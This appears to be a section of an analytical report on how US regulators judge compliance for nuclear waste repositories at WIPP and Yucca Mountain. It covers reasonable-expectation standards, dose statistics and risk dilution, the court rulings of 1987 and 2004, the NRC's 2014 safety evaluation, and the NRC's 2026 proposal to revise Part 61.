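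The charge of weaker science is harder to dismiss. EPA estimated that DOE's pessimistic assumptions in 1998 had understated the repository's performance by at least three to four orders of magnitude. Realistic assumptions could therefore cut the calculated dose by a factor of 1,000 or more without any change to the repository, and a worse repository might then pass. EPA had a reason to stress this gain, since it wrote the assessment to show that its rule would not raise DOE's costs. Nearly all the corrections it listed would lower or delay the dose. Pessimistic assumptions can protect against unnoticed mistakes, and the history of the infiltration estimates shows that such mistakes happen.

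Critics could also point to EPA's 1999 explanation in the Federal Register that reasonable expectation would allow less confidence in the numbers as the compliance period grew. EPA said that a period of hundreds of thousands of years would require less weight of evidence than one of 10,000 years. It was then proposing a limit for only the first 10,000 years, but the present rule applies limits for a million years.

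Nevada thought great uncertainty should count against DOE. It wanted the limit to apply to the highest dose the repository would ever cause, even if this came after 10,000 years. EPA worried that the calculated range for such a distant dose might be too wide to judge. Nevada replied that if the range spanned five orders of magnitude around the limit, the NRC should reject the application.

EPA answered the charge of weaker science by saying that DOE would need a serious research program to defend its ranges. This is a good answer to the claim that the standard permits careless work, but it does less to address the worry about lost safety margins, because even careful scientists can misjudge a range. EPA had told the NRC that safety margins belonged in the dose limit.

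The strength of Nevada's argument about wide ranges depends on where the range lies. In DOE's assessment for the site recommendation, nine-tenths of the calculated doses at 10,000 years fell between about 0.000001 and 0.01 mSv a year. This range spans four orders of magnitude, but all of it is far below the limit of 0.15 mSv. If the model is sound, the regulator can be very unsure of the dose and still have good reason to expect compliance. Nevada would have a much stronger case if the range extended well above the limit.

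Reasonable expectation can remove a margin of safety that pessimistic assumptions would have provided, though it does not require poorer science. How much this matters depends on how strictly the NRC interprets "defensible" when it examines DOE's parameter ranges.

### What the other phrase would have changed

If the NRC had kept reasonable assurance for the period after closure, the calculations would probably have been much the same. In their 2003 notice, NRC staff described the same approach to reviewing the application whether the finding was reasonable assurance or reasonable expectation.

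At the licensing hearing, opponents could have cited decades of reactor decisions to argue for more certainty than DOE could provide. DOE might have expected this and chosen more pessimistic values in advance. To avoid this, EPA urged the NRC in June 1999 to let licensing boards accept well-supported judgments even if nobody could prove them beyond dispute.

Under "reasonable expectation," DOE can still use pessimistic values, and it used many of them in its assessment for the site recommendation. But the four characteristics are now part of the rule. In a hearing, DOE can cite them against an opponent who insists on the worst value for every input, and Nevada can cite them if DOE leaves out a harmful process because it is hard to measure.

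## How is compliance judged from a spread of calculated doses?

DOE's models give many possible doses for each future year, but the legal limit is a single number. The regulator must choose which statistic from the spread to compare with the limit, and the same results can pass or fail depending on that choice. EPA judges one US site, WIPP, mainly on the total radioactivity that could escape over 10,000 years, while the NRC judges the other, Yucca Mountain, on one person's dose in each year.

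### Where the spread comes from

Each run of the model uses one value for each uncertain input and produces one dose history, which gives a dose for every year of the period.

If analysts picked values purely at random, a small sample might contain hardly any high corrosion rates. DOE guarded against this with Latin hypercube sampling at Yucca Mountain and, according to EPA's *Compliance Assessment Statistics* (1998), at WIPP. For a sample of 300, the analysts divide each input's range into 300 slices of equal probability, take one value from each slice, and randomly combine the values into 300 sets, each with one value per input. The runs then cover every part of each range in proportion to its probability, though most combinations of values still go untried.

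The inputs are uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance, which analysts call aleatory uncertainty. For example, more research would not settle whether a strong earthquake will shake the repository in the year 9000. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which further tests can reduce. A given metal in given water has a definite corrosion rate, for instance, but nobody knows exactly what it is. Volcanic eruptions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Their timing depends on chance, and their yearly probability is poorly known. The published estimates that EPA cited for the yearly probability of an eruption disrupting Yucca Mountain ranged from one in a million to about one in two billion.

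DOE kept the two apart by calculating in two layers. It took one set of values for the things it did not know, calculated the doses from many possible sequences of chance events, and averaged them according to their probabilities. It repeated this for each of the 300 sets used in its *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in its 2008 license application. For each set, DOE calculated average doses separately for slow corrosion, packages and drip shields defective from the start, molten rock entering the tunnels, an eruption, ground shaking, and movement on a fault, then added them together to get one dose history.

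Each of the 300 histories is therefore already an average over chance. A possible eruption, for example, appears in every history as a small, probability-weighted addition to the dose. The differences between the histories reflect only what DOE does not know. So if 290 of them stay below 0.15 mSv in some year, that does not mean the real dose has a 290 in 300 chance of staying below that level.

### Three ways to summarize the same results

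The regulator could judge compliance by the mean dose, the median (half the doses are above it and half below), or a high percentile such as the 95th. DOE's *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* plots the mean, the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles against time.

The mean and the median of calculated repository doses differ because the doses are not spread evenly around a central value. A dose cannot fall below zero, but it can be hundreds of times larger than the median, partly because the model multiplies many uncertain quantities together. Analysts often describe such results with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the doses follow a bell curve.

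Take an invented repository whose calculated dose in some year is lognormal, with a median of 0.01 mSv and a geometric standard deviation of 10. This means that about two-thirds of the runs lie within a factor of 10 of the median, between 0.001 and 0.1 mSv. The other two statistics follow from these numbers:

mean = 0.01 × exp[(ln 10)² / 2] ≈ 0.14 mSv

95th percentile = 0.01 × 10^1.645 ≈ 0.44 mSv

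| Statistic | Dose in the year | Against a limit of 0.15 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01 mSv | Passes by a factor of 15 |
| Mean | 0.14 mSv | Passes narrowly |
| 95th percentile | 0.44 mSv | Fails by a factor of 3 |

The repository is the same in every row. About 12 percent of the runs exceed the limit, but people who agree on that figure can still reach opposite conclusions about compliance if they judge by different statistics.

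The highest 5 percent of the runs contribute about three-quarters of the mean, so the mean depends heavily on how high those doses are. With a geometric standard deviation of 11 instead of 10, the median would still be 0.01 mSv, but the mean would rise to 0.18 mSv and the repository would fail to comply.

The same sensitivity makes the mean hard to estimate. If analysts drew 300 runs from this distribution purely at random, the standard error of their mean, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, would be about 0.12 mSv. One team might calculate a mean of 0.08 mSv and another 0.25 mSv with the same model. With so much variation, 300 runs are too few to distinguish a true mean of 0.14 mSv from one of 0.16 mSv.

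### The tests at WIPP

EPA's main test at WIPP concerns releases to the "accessible environment." EPA's *CARD34 Results of PA* (2010), a review of DOE's calculations for the site, defines this as the ground surface, the air, surface water, and anything underground beyond the boundary of the controlled area. Some radionuclides are more harmful than others, so Part 191 gives each its own release limit, scaled to the amount of waste in the repository. DOE divides each radionuclide's release over 10,000 years by its limit and adds up the fractions, so a total of 1 uses up the whole allowance. If 30 percent of the allowance for plutonium-239 escapes and 20 percent of the allowance for americium-241, the total is 0.5.

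Under 40 CFR 191.13(a), the chance of a total above 1 must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of a total above 10 must be less than 1 in 1,000. DOE has to present its results as a complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF), a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size of release. The curve falls from left to right because larger releases are less likely to be exceeded. It must be below 0.1 at a release of 1 and below 0.001 at a release of 10.

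A curve can satisfy one condition and fail the other. For example, 10,000 simulated futures might share one set of input values but differ in chance events, such as when and where someone drills into the waste. If 800 of them release more than 1, the probability of exceeding 1 is 0.08, which is acceptable. If 20 of those 800 release more than 10, the probability of exceeding 10 is 0.002, twice what the rule allows.

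Each set of input values gives its own curve, so DOE ends up with hundreds of them. EPA's certification criteria for WIPP (40 CFR 194.34, *Results of performance assessments*) require DOE to display all the curves and show with at least 95 percent statistical confidence that their mean meets the release limits.

To find the mean curve, DOE averages the probabilities at each size of release. With only three equally plausible sets of inputs, the chances of exceeding the limit might be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.21. Their mean is 0.08, so the repository passes at that point even though one of its three curves fails. This is accepted because 0.08 is the overall chance of exceeding the limit if the three sets are equally likely to be true.

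The criteria also determine how many curves DOE needs. At releases of 1 and 10, the highest curve DOE generates must have at least a 0.95 probability of lying above the 99th percentile of all the curves the model could produce. A single random curve has a 0.99 chance of lying below that percentile. The chance that all *n* independent curves lie below it is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one lies above it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The requirement becomes:

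1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

DOE therefore needs 299 curves, and it ran 300 for WIPP, in three batches of 100. The derivation of 299 assumes independent draws. DOE used Latin hypercube sampling, in which taking a value from one slice rules that slice out for the rest of the sample, so the draws are not quite independent and 299 is only approximate.

The highest curve does not have to comply. The sample-size rule only makes it likely that EPA will see something close to the worst result the model can produce. The 95 percent confidence requirement covers only sampling error, which is how far the mean of 300 curves might differ from the mean of an unlimited number, so it does not protect against a mistake that every run shares.

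WIPP must also meet a dose limit of 0.15 mSv a year for 10,000 years, assuming nobody disturbs the site, and separate limits for groundwater. For these limits, 40 CFR 194.55, *Results of compliance assessments*, has the same rule about sample size and requires DOE to show with 95 percent confidence that both the mean and the median comply. In practice, compliance depends on the higher of the two, which is nearly always the mean when results are skewed.

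### Yucca Mountain and the proposal to use the median

EPA's 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain required the NRC to judge compliance by the mean dose. Analysts average the dose histories year by year, and the highest point on the resulting curve must not exceed the limit. Unlike the requirements for WIPP, the rule does not call for 95 percent statistical confidence.

In 2004 a federal court struck down the rule's 10,000-year compliance period, so EPA had to write a limit for the time beyond 10,000 years. In August 2005 EPA proposed to keep comparing the mean dose with a limit of 0.15 mSv for the first 10,000 years. From then until a million years, it proposed to compare the median dose with a limit of 3.5 mSv (350 millirem), which was its estimate of the difference between natural background radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado.

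EPA argued that a few extreme results could pull the mean far from most of the results. It expected DOE to cope with growing uncertainty over hundreds of thousands of years by adding pessimistic assumptions, which would produce more of those extreme results. EPA cited DOE's earlier calculations as an example. When analysts assumed that drilling or molten rock disrupted the repository early, the mean dose at some times was higher than the 95th percentile.

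A few high doses can raise the mean above the 95th percentile. For example, if 97 of 100 runs give no dose and three give 10 mSv, the mean is 0.3 mSv and the 95th percentile is zero.

EPA also considered the geometric mean, which analysts find by averaging the logarithms of the doses. It has the opposite weakness, because very small doses affect it too much. A calculation may produce a dose of 10⁻²⁰ millirem, which is physically meaningless, but its logarithm is −20 and no realistic high dose could balance it. A dose of exactly zero has no logarithm, so analysts would have to discard it or replace it with an arbitrary number. The median can include zeros, and extremely small doses don't distort it.

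Another option was to test the distribution at two points. For example, at least 10 percent of the runs would have to peak at or below 0.15 mSv, and no more than 10 percent could peak above an upper limit such as 3.5 mSv. EPA rejected this after working through two sets of 100 runs. One set failed because 11 runs were slightly above the upper limit and only nine were at or below 0.15 mSv, with the next at 0.16 mSv, although most of its doses were below 1 mSv. The other set passed with ten runs at 5 mSv or more, ten at 0.15 mSv and most of the rest well above 1 mSv, even though its mean was probably higher. EPA's own release test at WIPP has the same weakness to some extent, because a release of 1.1 and a release of 9 count equally against the 1-in-10 condition. EPA acknowledged the resemblance and said that the WIPP test had worked.

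Part 191 and EPA's 1999 proposal for Yucca Mountain had both required the higher of the mean and the median. EPA now wanted to use the median, which it expected to be lower than the mean. This would have loosened the standard further, on top of the higher limit. A repository with the spread of doses in the lognormal example could have had a median of 3.5 mSv and complied, even though its mean was about 50 mSv, the most a US nuclear worker may receive in a year.

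### The 2008 rule and DOE's results

EPA's final rule of October 2008 lowered the limit for the later period to 1 mSv (100 millirem) and applied the arithmetic mean throughout the million years. Together, these changes made the rule about 50 times stricter than the proposal for a repository with the same spread as the example. The NRC put the new limit into its own rules in March 2009.

EPA justified its return to the mean chiefly by citing the National Academy of Sciences, which had recommended comparing "the mean values of calculations" with the standard. Congress had told EPA to follow the Academy's findings, and the court had just ruled against EPA for departing from them. In the final rule, EPA did not answer the statistical objections it had raised three years earlier.

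The rule also limits what can contribute to the spread. DOE chooses the features, events and processes for its model based on the first 10,000 years, and uses the same list for the rest of the million. It must then add certain effects of earthquakes, molten rock, climate change and general corrosion. It may represent the climate after 10,000 years with constant conditions that the NRC specifies, which avoids disputes over when each wet period will begin. EPA set the end of the period at exactly one million years for a similar reason. The Academy had said "on the order of" a million, and EPA feared endless debate over whether a late peak in dose fell inside the period.

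DOE applied for its license in June 2008, four months before the final rule, when EPA was still proposing to judge doses after 10,000 years by the median. The highest mean dose DOE calculated for the first 10,000 years was about 0.0024 mSv a year, roughly one-sixtieth of the limit. For the rest of the million years, the highest mean was about 0.02 mSv a year, one-fiftieth of the limit EPA later adopted, and the highest median was about 0.01 mSv. Ground shaking and molten rock in the tunnels accounted for most of the mean.

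DOE's results were so far below the limits that its calculation complied whether judged by the mean or the median, despite the long dispute over which to use. Sampling error was not a serious concern either. DOE repeated its calculations with three separate samples, put confidence intervals around the mean, and compared a sample of 300 with one of 1,000 for the slow-corrosion case. An error large enough to change whether the calculation complied would have to be in the model itself or in the ranges DOE chose for its inputs.

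### Is the mean the right statistic?

The best argument for using the mean dose is that it can be converted into a risk of cancer. US regulators assume that this risk is proportional to dose. On that assumption, multiplying the mean dose by a constant gives a person's overall chance of getting cancer from the repository, taking account of everything in the model that might happen. The median can't be converted in this way. If 60 percent of runs gave no dose and 40 percent gave 10 mSv, the median would be zero, and a regulator who looked only at the median would approve a repository with a mean dose of 4 mSv.

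Means are also easier to combine. The mean dose from earthquakes plus the mean dose from eruptions is the mean dose from both, but medians and other percentiles do not add up in this way.

EPA's complaint that the mean gives too much weight to extreme results is persuasive in some cases but not in others. In the example with three runs at 10 mSv, only the mean, of the three statistics, shows any danger. If those runs represent something that could really happen, the mean should reflect them, and the 95th percentile is misleading because it sounds more cautious but doesn't show the danger.

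The mean dose can mislead if the high doses come from assumptions that DOE knows are too pessimistic. An international team that reviewed DOE's model for the site recommendation found that it mixed deliberately cautious values with realistic ranges. The team said the resulting average was "not the true mean in a statistical sense" and advised DOE to report its most probable range of doses as well. Switching to the median is an odd remedy because it would also reduce the influence of real dangers. Correcting the exaggerated inputs would address the problem directly, and DOE is already supposed to use defensible ranges under the reasonable expectation standard.

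A regulator might still prefer a high percentile, reasoning that people deserve protection even if the truth turns out to be worse than average. This is coherent, but it amounts to a stricter limit, though it can be a laxer one when the doses are as skewed as in the three-run example.

### Risk dilution

A more troubling objection is that the mean can be too low. Suppose every run of a model contains one peak of 1 mSv a year, lasting 1,000 years, and no dose at any other time. The analysts do not know when the peak will come, so they treat it as equally likely to begin at any time in the first 10,000 years.

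In year 5,000, about one run in ten is at its peak dose and the others are at zero, so the mean is about 0.1 mSv. The mean is about the same in nearly all other years. It never reaches the limit of 0.15 mSv, so the repository passes, even though every run gives a dose more than six times the limit for a thousand years.

*Risk Dilution in a HLW Repository Risk Assessment* (Bolado Lavin, 2006) defines risk dilution as underestimating risk, as measured by the peak of the mean dose, and describes two causes. Analysts may misjudge the uncertainty in their inputs or mishandle chance events whose effects are severe but brief or confined to a small area.

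Misjudging uncertainty is dangerous because a wide range looks cautious but can lower the mean dose. An analyst who is unsure how fast the packages corrode may widen the range of rates to be safe. The packages then fail at more widely scattered times in different runs, so the peaks overlap less and the mean falls. Better knowledge has the opposite effect. If new data showed that the peak in the example had to begin within a particular span of 4,000 years, the mean during most of that span would rise to 0.25 mSv, and the repository would no longer comply because scientists had learned more about it. Uncertainty about the size of a dose, however, usually raises the mean. In the lognormal example, a wider spread pushed it over the limit.

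The median would not help, because in any given year nine out of ten runs in the example are at zero, which makes the median zero too. EPA's 2005 proposal might have avoided the problem, because it described taking the highest dose from each run, whenever it occurred, and finding the median of those peaks. In the example, that would be 1 mSv.

The mean of 0.1 mSv can be defended as the correct figure for any particular person. Someone who will live around year 5,000 has a one in ten chance of living during the peak, and so faces the same average risk as someone certain to receive 0.1 mSv. If the regulator's aim is to limit each individual's risk, judged on what people know today, approving this repository is consistent with that aim. But the regulator would be sure that about 40 successive generations would receive more than six times the limit, without knowing which ones. That is hard to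 describe as a reasonable expectation that the exposed person will receive no more than 0.15 mSv a year. The mean is still worth calculating in such a case, but it should not be the only basis for judging compliance.

The simplest safeguard is for analysts to report the average of the peaks next to the peak of the average. In the example these are 1 mSv and 0.1 mSv, a gap wide enough for the regulator to notice. Publishing the individual histories serves the same purpose, and the WIPP criteria require this for the curves and doses there. WIPP's release test avoids dilution through timing because it adds up everything that escapes over 10,000 years, so a peak counts the same whenever it occurs in that period.

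Analysts can also fix the time of an event instead of averaging over possible times. In the prescribed drilling scenario for Yucca Mountain, DOE placed the drilling 200,000 years after closure. Because the scenario assumes drilling at that date, the calculated dose is not reduced to account for the low probability of drilling or uncertainty about when it would happen. DOE does average over time for molten rock and earthquakes, and it repeated some of those calculations with additional event dates to check that its sample had not missed short-lived peaks in dose.

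The constant climate in the 2008 rule removes one more source of scattered peaks, though EPA adopted it for other reasons. But a steady average climate might mask a high dose that a very wet period would cause.

### How other countries use the spread

Sweden limits risk instead of dose. The yearly chance that a person in the most exposed group will develop cancer or a hereditary effect because of the repository must not exceed one in a million. According to Hedin, who works for the Swedish company responsible for nuclear waste, analysts take the mean of the calculated doses at each time and multiply it by 0.073 per sievert. The limit therefore corresponds to a mean dose of about 0.014 mSv a year, roughly a tenth of the US limit for the first 10,000 years. Sweden averages the doses at each moment, as the United States does, so its calculation is also open to risk dilution.

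In a joint 2004 document that EPA described, French and Belgian regulators proposed judging scenarios separately. They would compare the dose from the expected course of events directly with the dose limit, and judge less likely courses case by case against other reference values that would not be absolute limits. An eruption with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a dose of 10 mSv would then be shown with both figures, whereas DOE's method adds 0.01 mSv to the mean. This gives the regulator more information, but the regulator has to decide how improbable an event must be to excuse a high dose. Using the mean avoids that decision because each dose is weighted by its probability.

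Britain has used a risk target that a repository could exceed if the regulator was satisfied that safety was adequate and that further improvement would cost disproportionately more. EPA considered such a target for the period after 10,000 years, but decided that a firm limit would be easier to apply and that people would see it as more rigorous.

Only the earlier of DOE's two mean doses for Yucca Mountain would meet the Swedish risk limit. The mean dose in the first 10,000 years, 0.0024 mSv, corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.2 in a million. The later mean of 0.02 mSv corresponds to about 1.5 in a million, which is too high for the Swedish limit even though the dose is one-fiftieth of the US limit. Swedish regulators would probably not reject a repository on that figure alone, because their draft guidance treated risk calculations beyond some thousands of years as illustrations of how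 well a repository protects people under stated assumptions.

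## How have courts and licensing reviews applied the standard?

Two federal appeals courts have heard challenges to reasonable expectation. The first upheld it in 1987, and the second left the question open in 2004. EPA first used the standard to certify WIPP in 1998, and NRC staff used it in 2014 to evaluate DOE's application for Yucca Mountain. No licensing board has decided a contested case under the standard.

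### Minnesota's challenge

Maine, Vermont and three environmental groups sued EPA over Part 191, its general rule of 1985. Minnesota and Texas brought separate challenges, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, decided them all together in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

Minnesota challenged the standard of proof, arguing that a reasonable expectation of compliance gave no assurance of protecting the public because the agencies applying the rule would have discretion to decide whether a repository met the release limits. EPA replied that projections over thousands of years were too uncertain for unequivocal proof, and that it wanted decisions based on "practically obtainable information and analysis."

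The judges sided with EPA. They thought it irrational to require proof that science cannot supply, and they doubted that anyone offering such proof would be honest about how much they knew. They agreed with Minnesota that the agencies would have some discretion, but considered this unavoidable given the state of the science.

This is a good answer to a demand for absolute proof, but Minnesota's complaint was about discretion. EPA could have left less discretion without requiring certainty, for example by requiring a stated level of confidence in the whole assessment. The judges did not compare reasonable expectation with such alternatives. They did not need to, because a court reviewing an agency's rule asks whether the agency had a rational basis for its choice, and judges defer to agencies most on questions at the edge of scientific knowledge. The decision therefore means that EPA was entitled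 to choose the standard, even if a stricter one would also have worked.

Part 191 also leaves the agencies less discretion than Minnesota suggested. It sets numerical limits on releases and on the probability of exceeding them, so the regulator is mainly left to decide whether to believe the calculation.

The judges seem to have seen little difference between reasonable assurance and reasonable expectation. When they explained the release limit for uranium, they wrote that a repository must give "reasonable assurance" of meeting it, although the rule requires a reasonable expectation.

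### What the First Circuit sent back

EPA was less successful in defending the provisions of Part 191 that protected individuals. These limited a person's whole-body dose to 25 millirem (0.25 mSv) a year, but only for the first 1,000 years after disposal. The judges objected to both the dose limit and the 1,000-year period.

Part 191 permitted a dose of 25 millirem a year, while EPA's limit for man-made radioactivity in public drinking water was 4 millirem a year. The judges expected much of the permitted dose to reach people through groundwater, so a repository could comply with Part 191 and still contaminate a water supply beyond the drinking-water limit. They accepted this within the controlled area, which could extend up to five kilometers from the waste, reasoning that the rock there is part of the containment and that Congress must have expected some contamination. Outside that area,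 they required EPA to match the drinking-water limit or explain why it had not.

The dispute over the 1,000-year period has more to do with proof. EPA had said that compliance would be difficult to demonstrate for much longer than that, because analysts would have to predict the concentration of radionuclides in every possible groundwater pathway over many thousands of years. But EPA acknowledged that very good engineered barriers, such as copper canisters, could ensure compliance for 10,000 years. It decided not to require them because they would do little to reduce the risk to the population as a whole.

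The First Circuit found this explanation inadequate. EPA had added the individual limit because a few people could face a high risk even if the risk to the whole population was low. EPA itself had warned that someone using contaminated groundwater near a repository might receive several rem (tens of millisieverts) a year. The court required EPA to reconsider the 1,000-year limit or give better reasons for it, but did not rule it out.

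In one dispute, the court accepted uncertainty as a reason not to require absolute proof, but in the other it did not accept difficulty of proof as a sufficient reason to end a limit after 1,000 years, since DOE could make compliance easier to prove by building a better repository.

The judges also sent back a set of groundwater limits because EPA had never proposed them for public comment. The limits protected only certain "Class I" groundwater, a category that EPA first published in August 1984, after the comment period had closed.

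Minnesota's challenge to the 10,000-year period for total releases failed. EPA had argued that this period was long enough to distinguish good repositories from poor ones and short enough that major geologic changes were unlikely. Its Science Advisory Board had agreed that analysts could extend their methods that far with reasonable confidence.

Although most of the challenges failed, the court vacated all of Part 191's disposal standards, including the paragraph on reasonable expectation that it had just upheld. Congress reinstated most of them in 1992. EPA issued new individual and groundwater limits in 1993, this time applying them for 10,000 years.

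### Why the 10,000-year period fell at Yucca Mountain

Nevada and several environmental groups challenged EPA's 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. One member of those groups, Ed Goedhart, lived and worked in Amargosa Valley, 18 miles from the site. The judges held that he could sue even though radionuclides might not reach his community for thousands of years, because the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of waste near his home.

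In the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the challengers won on one point, the standard's 10,000-year limit. In 1992 Congress had required EPA to write standards for Yucca Mountain "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that it saw no scientific basis for ending the individual standard at 10,000 years. It thought analysts could assess most of the repository's physical and geologic behavior for about a million years, and that some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. It recommended judging compliance at the time of greatest risk within the period when the geology remained stable.

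EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. It argued that a model could calculate a dose for the distant future, but the result might not be reliable enough to regulate by. It also wanted to be consistent with Part 191, with its own rules for other long-lived hazardous waste, and with many repository programs abroad. DOE supported EPA and called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable."

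The judges held that EPA had rejected the advice Congress told it to follow, without deciding whether EPA or the Academy was right about the models. They wrote that this might have been "a very different case" if EPA had started from the time of greatest risk and then made adjustments for policy reasons. EPA pointed out that its rule already required DOE to calculate the peak dose after 10,000 years and publish it in an environmental impact statement. This did not persuade the judges, because no limit applied to the result.

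The two courts reached different conclusions about the 10,000-year period mainly because the law had changed. In 1987 the judges deferred to EPA as the expert agency, but Congress later chose the Academy as the scientific adviser for Yucca Mountain. The D.C. Circuit therefore did not establish that 10,000 years is too short for a repository elsewhere.

At Yucca Mountain, however, EPA could no longer deal with growing uncertainty by ending the limits at 10,000 years. After EPA adopted its million-year rule in 2008, the NRC had to decide whether DOE could show a reasonable expectation that doses would comply hundreds of thousands of years from now.

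### What the court said about the NRC's rule

Nevada, Clark County and Las Vegas challenged Part 63 in the same case. The judges vacated its 10,000-year period because the NRC's rule had to be consistent with EPA's. None of Nevada's other objections succeeded, and the judges left some undecided.

One objection was that Part 63 did not make the rock the main barrier, or even set a minimum performance for each barrier. Part 60 does set such minimums. The judges found that Congress had required "a system of multiple barriers" without ranking them. They also accepted the NRC's reasons for dropping the minimums, which were that methods of assessing a whole repository had improved over 15 years, and that separate minimums might not provide an independent check because estimates for a single barrier suffered from many of the same uncertainties as estimates for the whole repository.

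The NRC's argument about independence is sound when the estimates of package life and final dose use the same data. If analysts have misjudged how much water enters the mountain, both estimates may be wrong. But minimums for individual barriers could still have prevented DOE from relying almost entirely on one of them.

Nevada also challenged the wording of Part 63. Before authorizing construction, the NRC must "consider" whether the site and design comply with the rules for the period after closure. Nevada argued that this would let the NRC authorize a repository despite strong evidence that it would not comply. The judges refused to decide the issue because Nevada had not raised it while the NRC was writing Part 63.

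Finally, Nevada argued that the NRC had abandoned reasonable assurance for reasonable expectation, and that this standard was vague and violated the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC replied in its brief that there was "no consequential difference" between the two standards, and its lawyer confirmed at oral argument that they were the same in substance. Nevada welcomed this as a concession, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not need to resolve the matter.

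The NRC kept its wording, but Nevada can now quote the NRC's concession at a licensing hearing and argue that reactor decisions about reasonable assurance apply to Yucca Mountain. EPA had hoped to keep those decisions from applying by changing the phrase. DOE could answer that a licensing board must follow the characteristics of reasonable expectation listed in Part 63, regardless of the reactor decisions. Neither appeals court decided whether reasonable expectation satisfies the Atomic Energy Act when the NRC licenses a repository.

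### The NRC staff's evaluation of Yucca Mountain

NRC staff began their review of DOE's application in 2008 but stopped after the Obama administration halted the project. In 2011 they published their technical work on the period after closure without saying whether DOE had complied with the rules. The appeals court in Washington ordered the NRC to resume the review in August 2013, because the law required it to act on the application and it still had about $11 million for the work.

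In October 2014 the staff published volume 3 of their safety evaluation report, which covers the repository after closure. Subject to proposed conditions, they found with reasonable expectation that DOE's proposal met the requirements, including the limits on individual dose, on the dose from someone drilling into the waste, and on groundwater contamination.

The staff reached this conclusion by following their 2003 review plan. They first examined DOE's description of the barriers: the rock above the tunnels, the engineered parts such as packages and drip shields, and the rock below. They next checked DOE's reasons for leaving some features, events and processes out of its model. Then they reviewed the separate models, such as those for climate, corrosion and the movement of radionuclides in groundwater.

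For each model, the staff generally asked whether DOE had enough data, whether its ranges reflected the uncertainty in those data, whether it had considered other plausible ways of modeling the process, and whether tests, field observations or natural analogues supported the results. They compared the calculated doses with the limits only after judging whether the models were acceptable.

Over many years, the staff and their contractors in San Antonio had also built their own performance assessment model, which helped them learn which parts of the repository most affected dose. During the review, they used simpler calculations to check whether DOE's results were plausible.

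Such checks can reveal a programming error or a dose that is inconsistent with how the barriers are supposed to work. They are less likely to catch mistakes in the site data, because the staff had to take much of it from DOE.

The evaluation also gives little indication of how much uncertainty the staff would tolerate in a closer case. DOE's mean doses were so far below the limits that the staff could have doubted several of its models and still expected the repository to comply.

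The staff's finding did not authorize construction, and DOE lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. The staff completed the missing part of the environmental review in 2016, but the Commission still had to hold a contested hearing before it could decide on the application.

The NRC suspended that hearing in September 2011 with almost 300 objections, called contentions, still unresolved. Some of Nevada's concerned the drip shields, which DOE planned to install only shortly before closure, about a century after it began placing waste in the tunnels. Nevada doubted that DOE could count on a future government to pay for and install them. DOE's calculations assumed the shields would be in place, so without them the calculations would not match the repository as built.

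At a hearing, Nevada's lawyers could cross-examine DOE's experts about why they chose a particular range of corrosion rates, and call experts who would have chosen a different one. The staff had questioned DOE in writing, but DOE did not have to face an opponent with its own witnesses. EPA also certified WIPP without cross-examination, relying on written comments and public hearings. It is still unknown how a licensing board would decide between two ranges that both seem defensible.

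### Low-level waste and the 2026 proposal

US agencies use both standards of proof for low-level waste, which includes contaminated clothing, filters and equipment that operators usually bury near the surface. Part 61, the NRC's rule for commercial disposal sites, has long required "reasonable assurance" that doses will stay within its limits. DOE regulates the disposal of much of its own low-level waste under DOE Order 435.1. The manual DOE issued with the order in 1999 requires a "reasonable expectation" of meeting its limits, including 25 millirem (0.25 mSv) a year to a member of the public. It also requires a performance assessment covering 1,000 years after closure.

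The two agencies therefore use different phrases for similar waste, although both rely on analyses of how a site will perform. This somewhat supports the NRC's statement in court that the choice of phrase makes little difference.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a major revision of Part 61. Its main aim, according to NRC (2026), is to provide a way to dispose of "Greater-Than-Class C" waste, which is more radioactive than the low-level waste that operators may normally bury near the surface. *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (Nuclear News, 2026) does not list a new standard of proof among the main changes.

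The proposal sets a compliance period of 1,000 years for sites without significant quantities of long-lived radionuclides, and 10,000 years for sites whose operators plan to accept them. Those operators would also have to analyze what happens after 10,000 years, but this analysis could be more qualitative. EPA's 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain similarly set a limit for 10,000 years and required only an analysis after that. The 2004 ruling does not prevent the NRC from taking this approach, because Congress's instruction to follow the Academy applied only to Yucca Mountain.

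The NRC would also require a safety case. When it proposed an earlier version of the revision in 2015, it described a safety case as the technical analyses together with the evidence and reasoning that support them, including information on how the site avoids depending on a single barrier. One participant at a public meeting called the requirement duplicative and unnecessary for a license application or renewal, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting* (2026). The staff asked the participant to elaborate in writing.

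A safety case is useful if it makes the operator explain in one place why anyone should believe the application's calculations and what would happen if an important assumption were wrong. An application can contain hundreds of pages of calculations without that explanation. The participant would be right if operators only copied the rest of their application into a new document.

McGuire (2026) reported that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance generally supported the proposal but had concerns about the compliance periods. The Alliance was also concerned about how the proposal treated the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable." The NRC would remove that requirement from two of Part 61's performance objectives, including the one that protects the public from releases, and refer to fixed dose limits instead. An operator whose calculated dose was just below the limit might then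 have less reason to reduce it further. Any error in the calculation would matter more, because the real dose would be closer to the limit.

The rule was still a proposal in August 2026, when the NRC published its summary of the meeting. The executive order behind it gave the NRC 18 months to finish revising its regulations (NRC, *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Public Meeting*, 2026). President Trump signed the order in May 2025, so the deadline was November 2026.

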